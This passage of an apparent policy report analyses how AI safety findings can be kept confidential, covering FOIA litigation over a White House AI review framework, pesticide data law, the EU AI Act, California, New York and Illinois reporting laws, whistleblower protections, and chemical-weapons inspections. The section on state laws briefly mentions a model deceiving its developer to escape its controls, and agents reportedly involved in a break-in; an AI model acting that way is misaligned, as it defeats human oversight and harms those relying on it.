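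In a declaration to the court, Protect Democracy (2026) said that BIS and the Treasury hadn't acknowledged its requests by September 1. The science office had replied that it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email.

Protect Democracy sued that day. In a proposed order, it asked the judge to make the agencies hand over by September 30 everything they couldn't lawfully withhold, along with a "Vaughn index" of the rest (Protect Democracy, 2026). A Vaughn index describes each withheld record and justifies withholding it, without revealing what it says.

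The science office produced 132 pages within about two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that nearly all of them were blanked out. The pages showed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussion.

On September 15 the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of records. On October 30 ONCD, responding for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The news site Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index.

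| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no document described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. ONCD identified the draft order as its only record of the legal authority for both programmes, and withheld it under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The earliest of the 28 messages predates the framework by more than a month, so the government was approving partners before it had finished writing the rules.

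As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions. A judge could still order the government to release some of the records.

### How well the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 covers records that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. ONCD wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Yet in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, and the administration had shown it to company staff. If the document was classified then, everyone who saw it should have had a security clearance. If officials classified it afterwards, they had to follow stricter rules. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency that has already received a FOIA request must decide whether to classify each document individually, under the direction of a senior official. The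 order also forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

Judges usually defer to the government on national security, so an Exemption 1 claim may succeed anyway. The framework might also refer to the NSA's classified threshold. That would justify redacting those passages, but it is a weaker reason to keep all seven pages secret.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically protects, and here the government relies on the 2015 Act. That argument looks weak because the Act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that someone shares with the government. The government wrote the framework itself, and a list of companies approved to use a model doesn't describe a threat.

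Exemption 4 matters most to a developer. It covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. ONCD claims it only for the 28 messages, arguing that officials derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence.

The Supreme Court settled much of what "confidential" means in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps. For decades, courts had asked whether releasing such figures would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and a trial judge ordered disclosure because she found too little harm. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade group did and won. Six justices held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily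 keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They left open whether the assurance is essential.

An NDA with the government can't override FOIA, but it is good evidence that the government gave the discloser an assurance of privacy. A developer can also defend its information in court after the agency stops defending it, as the grocers did. Agencies must generally notify a company before releasing anything it marked as confidential, so the developer should have time to object.

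A's prompts and tools would easily fit Exemption 4. The existence of the capability would fit less well, especially if A planned to announce it. The claim could also weaken over time. Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm, which a federal appeals court held in 2022 means, under Exemption 4, harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. An elicitation method that every competitor had already surpassed might no longer qualify.

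It is harder to say whether the names of the trusted partners can be withheld. Customer lists are a classic commercial secret. But in a 2023 case about companies that had supplied drugs for executions, the appeals court for Washington, where Protect Democracy sued, held that a company's name doesn't become "commercial" merely because publicity might hurt its business. The government will have to show that the 28 messages reveal a developer's customers, and not only whom the government chose to favour.

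So far, FOIA has posed little risk to the secrecy of what developers submitted. Getting even a list of the withheld records took a lawsuit and twelve weeks, which is fairly quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. Reporters learned far more about the framework from people who had attended a meeting than from FOIA requests.

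### Who benefits from the secrecy

The government has defended the secrecy by citing national security and the confidentiality of developers' customer lists and its own internal discussions. There are sensible reasons to keep parts of the system secret. If the NSA published its threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government would learn which abilities worry the United States. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find out which companies hold an unreleased model, and some of those companies may guard it less well than its developer does.

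On September 9, a coalition of 28 groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but argues that it must disclose the standards, structure and operation of the review. The groups say that showing the rules only to the largest companies could help those companies shape regulation and entrench their products.

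Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, although Fortune's list of attendees includes some smaller companies. An open-source developer has less need to see the text if the framework exempts its models. A small company building a closed model is at a greater disadvantage because it can't tell whether its next model will need a review, while its larger competitors have been able to plan for one and comment on a draft.

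The critics also object that outsiders can't check how officials use their discretion. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies and shouldn't expect the public to trust it blindly. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by PBS, called the order "a step in the right direction" but considered giving the NSA's director so much discretion a "dangerous precedent". Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would allow compulsory review. If developers feel obliged to take part anyway, a court may never rule on whether the government can require it.

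These complaints are strongest when they concern the secrecy of the confidentiality terms. An attacker would learn very little from published rules on what officials may do with a model, who may see it and how a developer can complain. The Frontier Model Forum published its nine permitted uses without revealing anything its members had shared, and NIST published the template for its consortium's contracts. If the White House published its terms, developers it hasn't invited could judge whether to bring it a warning, and those it has invited would have a published text to hold officials to.

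## When a statute replaces the contract: pesticide data, the EU AI Act and US state laws

A legislature has to publish the laws it passes, while the White House can keep its confidentiality terms secret. A statute can also bind officials who never signed an NDA, and make companies report things they would rather keep to themselves. But companies lose the chance to negotiate the terms. American pesticide makers have been subject to a law like this since the 1970s.

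### Monsanto's safety data

A company may not sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. To register it, the company must submit test data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on such data. It tested about 10,000 chemicals for each one it sold, and a new pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop.

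In 1978 Congress let the EPA use one company's pesticide data to judge a competitor's application and release much of that data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the new rules, partly because they gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Monsanto's trade secrets were property, which the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking for public use without just compensation. But whether the EPA was taking anything depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

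| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing explicit about health and safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited exclusive use, then use by rivals, with some public disclosure | No |

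The justices asked whether Monsanto could reasonably have counted on secrecy when it invested in the data. For the first period, Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law that also covers officials who test AI models. The Court replied that it punishes unauthorised disclosure but guarantees nothing to the company. Congress could authorise disclosure later, and a company in a heavily regulated industry should have expected that it might. Justice O'Connor disagreed in part because she thought publishing the earliest data would also be a taking.

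From 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides. The middle period was the only one in which the government had given an explicit guarantee and then broken it. For those years, the Court treated use by others as seriously as disclosure, since either would destroy the competitive advantage that made the data valuable.

Even so, Monsanto couldn't stop the EPA. The Court threw out the trial judge's order and left Monsanto to seek payment, first from the rivals who relied on its data and, if that fell short, from the government. A developer with an explicit federal promise may therefore have a right to compensation if the government changes its mind, but it can't insist on secrecy. Without an explicit promise, it may not even get compensation. Developer A's agreement with CAISI should explicitly promise both secrecy and limited use.

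The ruling would be less help if a careless official leaked A's file, because it concerned official policy, and a taking generally has to result from something the government authorised. A state also cannot always protect itself by announcing its terms in advance. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies submit ingredient lists the state could then publish, even though the companies knew the terms.

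### Could rivals pay to use a safety finding?

Under the 1978 rules, a company has exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. For the next five years, a rival can rely on the data if it offers to pay. If the two can't agree on a price, either can demand binding arbitration, and a company that refuses to take part loses its claim. After fifteen years, the EPA can use the data for anyone.

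The rival only has to cite the data, not read them. The original company doesn't have to prove that the rival used its data, because the rival has to ask the EPA to rely on them. By contrast, Propel had to reconstruct Phillips 66's use of its secrets from emails and download logs, and xAI never got that far against OpenAI.

Congress could have treated pesticides like food additives. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Court that only the first company had to submit safety data for a food additive. The public could see those data, and competitors could sell copies without any approval. This approach spreads safety information fastest but gives the first company little reward for producing it.

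Payment is harder to arrange in AI than for pesticides because developer A's test results describe only A's model, whereas a toxicity study is useful to anyone who sells the same chemical. But developer B could still use the test itself, including A's prompts, tools and simulated networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A spends $6 million building a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. If a regulator runs it on two rivals' models and each rival pays A a third of the cost, A ends up paying $2 million for a test it would have needed anyway. If the regulator uses its own computers, the rivals learn how their models scored without seeing A's method.

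But the EPA can refuse to register a pesticide without data, and no US regulator has that power over AI models. B could decline the test and save its $2 million. A fee would therefore discourage the use that A wants, unless the law made the test compulsory or the government paid. Ten years of exclusive use would make no sense for a warning, which is meant to reach rivals immediately.

Setting the price would also be difficult. The trial judge in Monsanto's case complained that the statute gave arbitrators no guidance on fair compensation, and courts could review their decisions only for fraud or misrepresentation. A might ask for far more than a third of its costs if it could also sell the same method as a commercial bug-finding service. Payment seems worth trying for expensive tests that every developer has to run, such as those involving laboratory work, but it would be of little help with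 an urgent warning.

The pesticide law also separates what a product does from how a company makes it. Most people can ask to see the health data, but the EPA needs the owner's consent to give it to foreign or multinational pesticide companies. Manufacturing processes generally stay secret unless disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. In A's case, the strength of the capability resembles health data, and how it arose in training resembles a manufacturing process. The elicitation method again fits neither category neatly.

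### What developers report to the EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

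Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report covers nearly everything in A's finding:

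- It includes all relevant test results, with comparisons to human performance where they apply.
- It explains how the developer elicited the model's abilities.
- It contains at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.
- It tells the AI Office about changes that affect the wider risk, such as a new architecture that greatly improves capabilities, or a scaling law that points to new ways of improving them.
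- It outlines how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months.

A developer would probably hesitate to share any of these with a rival. The report must also be unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. US law might, for example, stop an American developer from giving the EU the results of classified tests that CAISI or the NSA ran on its model.

The timing works less well for a warning. If A finds in March that an unreleased model can take over a company network, and plans to launch it in October, the Model Report isn't due until October. If the AI Office agrees, A could then submit an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full report.

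Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fall under the five-day deadline, because the Code covers incidents throughout a model's life. A's discovery in a simulated network isn't an incident, because it harmed nobody.

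### Article 78 and its missing remedy

Article 78 of the EU AI Act takes the place of an NDA. It binds the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act, and it protects trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

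That comes close to a permitted-use clause, but Article 78 doesn't explicitly forbid officials to use the information for something else in the meantime. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, does provide that information the AI Office collects under its new supervisory powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". But those powers concern certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The amendments left Article 78 and the main duties for the models themselves unchanged.

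National regulators may ask the AI Office to obtain a model's documentation when they strictly need it, according to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 contains no general duty to consult the developer first.

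Article 78 also leaves the authorities free to issue warnings. Under the Code, a signatory identifying risks in its own model must consider relevant information that the AI Office sends it. The AI Office could read A's report, remove A's name and methods, and advise B to test for autonomous attacks on networks. B would then have to consider the warning, and A would have disclosed nothing to B. The Code does not oblige the AI Office to send such a warning, but neither California's nor New York's law offers a comparable route.

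Article 78 gives developer A no remedy if an official breaks it. A would have to sue the Union in the EU's courts, under the EU's general rules, within five years. It would need to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, an actual loss, and a causal link between them. Such a suit would be no easier to win than one in an American court.

Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, won such a case. In 1973 he gave the Commission documents about his employer's anticompetitive practices. The Commission later passed copies to Roche, which used them to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested and convicted him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to compensate him, but only for half his loss, because he had also been careless. Members of the public can also request EU documents,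 but the Commission may withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed their own reporting laws for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53's text. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed in July.

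| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Regular confidential reports | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally, usually every three months | The same | Periodic summaries of the same kind |
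| What developers may redact | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in the documents they publish | The same | Details in published audit reports |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-risk reports and staff reports are exempt | Incident reports and internal-risk reports are exempt | The Act amends the state's records law |

The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 lists the internal-risk summaries and the change to the records law. Illinois also goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. An auditor would see much more than the state does, so A would still need a good NDA with the auditor.

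The definition of an incident matters more to A than the deadlines. In California and New York, an incident generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A's finding about its unreleased model meets none of these conditions. If A was already using the model internally, the finding would belong in its next quarterly summary. Otherwise, the state might learn of it only from the public report A must issue when it releases the model.

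The Hugging Face break-in might not be reportable under the state laws either. Apparently nobody was killed or injured, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way these laws describe. EU rules, by contrast, probably require a report within five days.

These laws protect secrets mostly by requiring less information. A quarterly summary needn't contain A's prompts, so A has nothing to redact. When a developer removes something from a published document, it must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. METR similarly tells readers when a redaction affects its conclusions, but under these laws the company judges its own redactions.

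New York's exemption for internal-risk reports cites the wrong section of the Act. It refers to section 1421, but the duty to send the reports is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have copied California's wording without correcting the reference. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist's lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover these reports.

The states can also pass reports on. California may send incident reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies, and to the federal government, but officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. Quarterly summaries are not listed among the documents it may send. New York may send both kinds of report to other government bodies, and its officials "may consider" the risk to trade secrets but don't have to. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a developer that submits a report knowing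 these terms will struggle to complain when a state follows them. Neither statute gives the developer a specific remedy if an official leaks a report.

None of this reaches B quickly. California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. These reports will arrive too late to help B with its next release, and so few companies build the largest models that readers may still guess which company a report describes.

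SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreement with A barred A from telling anyone about a classified test, A could argue that it needn't report the result to California. Warning the federal government could therefore leave the state with less information.

### What an NDA cannot stop an employee from reporting

An NDA between companies A and B works only if their employees also keep quiet, so both rely on their contracts with staff. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

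OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal regulators.

US law already gave employees some protection. Since 2016, people have been immune from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But building a model that can break into networks isn't in itself illegal, so an employee who reports only that danger may not be protected.

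California's SB 53 fills part of that gap by barring frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, even if no one has broken a law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

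But SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper or a rival's safety team. The law wouldn't have protected Kokotajlo's freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. It also refers only to employees, so it may not cover people who have already left.

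Illinois protects whistleblowers too, but New York's RAISE Act has no section on them. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It also sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time. Under the Code, a ban on retaliation also counts as a sign of a healthy company.

SB 53 is least clear about a warning shared between companies. Suppose B's safety researcher reads A's file under an NDA, decides that A is about to release something catastrophic, and tells the attorney general. The statute protects reports about "the frontier developer's activities", which most naturally means the activities of the researcher's own employer. B might then be free to discipline her, and A might accuse B of breaking the NDA. The two companies could settle this in advance by letting staff on both sides report serious dangers to the authorities.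 A would have to accept that its warning might reach the government through B, and that officials might act on it as they did against Fable 5.

### Whether penalties make companies share less

The FMF argues that companies will tell each other less if an informal exchange can trigger formal reporting duties. Some rules do give B a reason not to listen. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige B to update its own Model Report, so a frank call from A could give B weeks of paperwork. In New York, the 72 hours can start when B learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident involving its own model has occurred, and a call from A might supply the missing facts.

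An honest incident report may also reveal a separate offence, because California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. The Code's recital that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing" doesn't stop a regulator from investigating what the report describes.

The size of the penalties matters as well. Leaving aside ethics and reputation, a company will report when

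*q* × *F* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the authorities discover its silence, *F* is the fine, and *c* is what reporting would cost in lost sales, legal fees and further investigation. Take *q* as 20%. California's maximum of $1 million per violation then justifies reporting only if it costs the company less than $200,000. For a developer with $30 billion in turnover, the EU's 3% maximum is $900 million, which would justify reporting at a cost of up to $180 million. New York's fines, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations, are closer to California's.

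The state fines therefore seem too small either to deter large developers from talking to each other or to make them disclose a damaging report. The FMF's argument is more convincing about Europe. Yet the EU also has a rule that every signatory must explain how it elicited its model's most dangerous abilities, and voluntary exchange has never visibly produced such a rule. The FMF can't show that its members would share these methods with each other if the fines disappeared.

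The two systems also overlap less than the argument implies, because A can warn B about an unreleased model without triggering a deadline in California or New York.

Aviation offers a way to limit the remaining conflict. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Legislators could adopt part of this for AI by providing that a message sent through the FMF doesn't start a reporting deadline and can't be used as evidence for a fine. Developers would still have to report an incident once they had confirmed it themselves. B would then have less to fear from taking A's call, and A couldn't justify not telling a regulator by saying it had told five competitors.

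## Confidentiality between states: chemical inspections and the Iraq weapons inspectors

A domestic regulator is bound by law to keep secrets, and a developer can at least try to enforce that law in court. This is little help when the warning goes to a foreign government. Suppose developer A's unreleased model can attack software that power grids use worldwide, and A wants to tell the Chinese government. A would have no practical way to make Beijing keep a promise of secrecy.

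### Why a foreign government's promise is hard to enforce

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, US courts generally can't hear a lawsuit against a foreign state. The most relevant exception covers commercial activity, such as selling bonds. A could argue that signing an NDA is commercial, because private companies routinely do it. But A would mainly fear that an intelligence service might use the file, and courts treat spying as an act of state. The American businessman Elliott Broidy accused Qatar of hacking his company's computers and taking trade secrets. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that Qatar was immune.

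A could ask the foreign government to waive its immunity and accept arbitration in a neutral city, as governments often do when they borrow money or sell drilling rights. If A won, it would still have to find property that a court could legally seize, which excludes embassies and warships. A security ministry would probably refuse anyway, because the arbitrators would want to know which of its officials had read the file.

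Governments can't easily sue each other either. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China doesn't give general consent. When both states have consented, the court can protect confidential papers. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized papers from a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia over a gas treaty. Within three months the court ordered Australia to keep the papers sealed and not to use them against Timor-Leste.

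Even an honest ministry may be unable to keep its promise. If China's technology ministry kept A's file in a safe, Chinese intelligence might still read the emails about it, as Jake Williams assumed it had read Lenovo's and Alibaba's messages about Meltdown. The NSA might likewise read an American ministry's emails.

### How chemical inspectors protect company secrets

Governments have let foreign inspectors into private factories for nearly 30 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its 193 member states comply. Many ingredients of these weapons also have civilian uses, so inspectors have to visit commercial plants, whose owners worry about industrial espionage.

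The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, allows inspectors to request only the information they need to do their job. They may not record unrelated things they happen to see, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. All staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about activities on its territory.

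The OPCW's (2017) policy for carrying out the Annex sorts confidential information into three levels: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The top level includes diagrams of a plant's process and detailed lists of its customers. Inspectors may normally read these documents at the plant, and the company can keep them there.

Member states are also bound by a permitted-use clause, which requires them to treat information the OPCW gives them in confidence "exclusively in connection with" their rights and obligations under the Convention. The OPCW may ask each government how it handles this information, including who has received it. By mid-2022, only 123 governments had given details, according to a review by the OPCW (2023).

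The treaty has further rules for "challenge inspections", in which one state accuses another of cheating and demands a visit at short notice. The accused state may use managed access, which means shielding whatever the inspectors don't need to see. It can cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers from offices, or let the inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has been practised mainly in exercises.

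### An inspection of a commercial plant

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink and can also be turned into mustard gas. Before a routine inspection of a plant that makes it, the plant's government gets at least 48 hours' notice. The inspection begins with a briefing by the plant's staff and lasts no more than four days. In an example with invented numbers, the plant has declared 400 tonnes of production in a year.

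| The inspectors' question | What they examine | What the company can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declaration accurate? | Production records, reactors and storage tanks | Prices, profit margins and plans for new products |
| Has any thiodiglycol gone missing? | Records showing 380 tonnes sold and 20 in stock | Copies of the customer list |
| Does the plant also make weapons? | Pipes, safety equipment and waste, and samples if needed | The full chemical make-up of the samples |

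The arrangement in the last row relies on the inspectors' analytical instrument, which they can set to compare a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and hide everything else. They can then learn that the sample contains no mustard gas without learning which additive the company uses to improve its yield.

Inspectors still learn more than they write down. An experienced chemical engineer who walks past a reactor can estimate its capacity, and may remember a process diagram after the company has locked it away again. The OPCW limits how long most of its staff can stay, so former inspectors regularly look for new jobs, some presumably in the chemical industry. Their secrecy agreements ban them from using what they remember, but the OPCW has little chance of noticing if they do.

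A company whose secrets leaked would have few options. Under the Annex, the OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its staff, although its Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. If a government blames the OPCW for a breach, the dispute goes to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people nominated by member states. The company would have to persuade its government to bring the case. The Commission's recommendations are binding only when two states agree in advance to accept its decision. American companies have a better option, because a 1998 law lets them seek damages from their own government for wrongs that inspectors commit in the United States.

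### What has leaked from the OPCW

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission had never handled a real dispute by 2016, according to the report on its eighteenth meeting (OPCW, 2016). In May 2024 it was still practising on an invented case, according to Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*. Companies may have had nothing to complain about, they may not have noticed breaches, or their governments may have preferred to settle matters quietly.

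The OPCW's 2023 review counted 40 confidentiality incidents since late 2018, including 17 in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to work remotely. Almost all of these involved member states breaking the rules for sending confidential material. None of this suggests that a competitor obtained a company's process.

The best-documented breach came from the OPCW's 2018 investigation of a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. In May 2019, an engineering assessment by one of its inspectors, Ian Henderson, appeared on the website of a group that doubted the attack had happened. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson had misled university professors into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, then given them a USB drive containing Highly Protected files. It also found that a second inspector, Brendan Whelan,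 had discussed confidential details with staff after he left the organisation. Both men refused to cooperate, and the investigators couldn't establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

The OPCW censured them. Whelan appealed to an international employment tribunal. The blog post *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) reports that the tribunal awarded him €20,000 because the OPCW had followed a flawed procedure. He had asked for €350,000. The tribunal didn't rule on what happened in Douma. Whelan said the OPCW had manipulated evidence, which it denies. A secrecy agreement does little to deter someone who believes he is exposing a wrong, and AI developers will have employees like this too.

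On April 13, 2018, the Dutch security services disrupted a cyber operation by Russian military intelligence against the OPCW, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Russia is a member of the OPCW, which was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The Russian team had parked a car outside the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that the hackers hadn't got in, and DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018) reported that the Netherlands expelled four Russian officers.

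The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal case. He pointed to traces of a chemical called BZ, which Russia said it had never produced. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratory's work. To correct him, the OPCW had to reveal part of its testing method. A company that kept silent to protect its secrets would have left the false claim uncorrected.

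### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had a more serious confidentiality problem than a leak. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and gave it intelligence, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane on its behalf. UNSCOM needed the help because Iraq lied repeatedly and moved evidence ahead of the inspectors. From 1996, some inspectors carried equipment to listen to the Iraqi security forces who were hiding the evidence.

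In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. Confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told the *Post* that Annan had convincing evidence of this, but his spokesman said he had none. The State Department acknowledged that the United States had supported UNSCOM with intelligence and technology, but denied that it had done so to undermine Saddam Hussein's government. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, said he had accepted help only for disarmament.

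In March the *Post* went further, citing US officials and classified documents. It reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. It said the antennas had picked up Iraqi military communications, mostly unrelated to banned weapons, for about three years without UNSCOM's leaders knowing. Butler told the paper that if this was true, he and his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, had been "played for suckers". The US government didn't publicly confirm the operation. In 2002, Ekéus told Swedish radio that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own ends, including to learn about Saddam Hussein's movements.

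UNSCOM had agreed to the eavesdropping on Iraqi concealment, and the dispute was over what else the Americans did with the results. If the March report was right, however, the hidden antennas were misuse from the start by a government that had offered to help with the inspection. No secrecy agreement with the inspectors would have prevented this, because even UNSCOM's leaders did not know about it.

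The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces began bombing, so the revelations didn't drive them out. But the reports gave Iraq a much better excuse for keeping them out, and made UNSCOM hard to defend at the UN. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a new body, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than their governments. Hans Blix, who led it, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but get none in return. Inspectors didn't go back until November 2002, nearly four years after they had left. The United States invaded four months later to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

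### The US and China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China took a small step towards warning each other about AI. According to a White House fact sheet on President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the two countries would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting next by November, and create a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both plans in *Urgent* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

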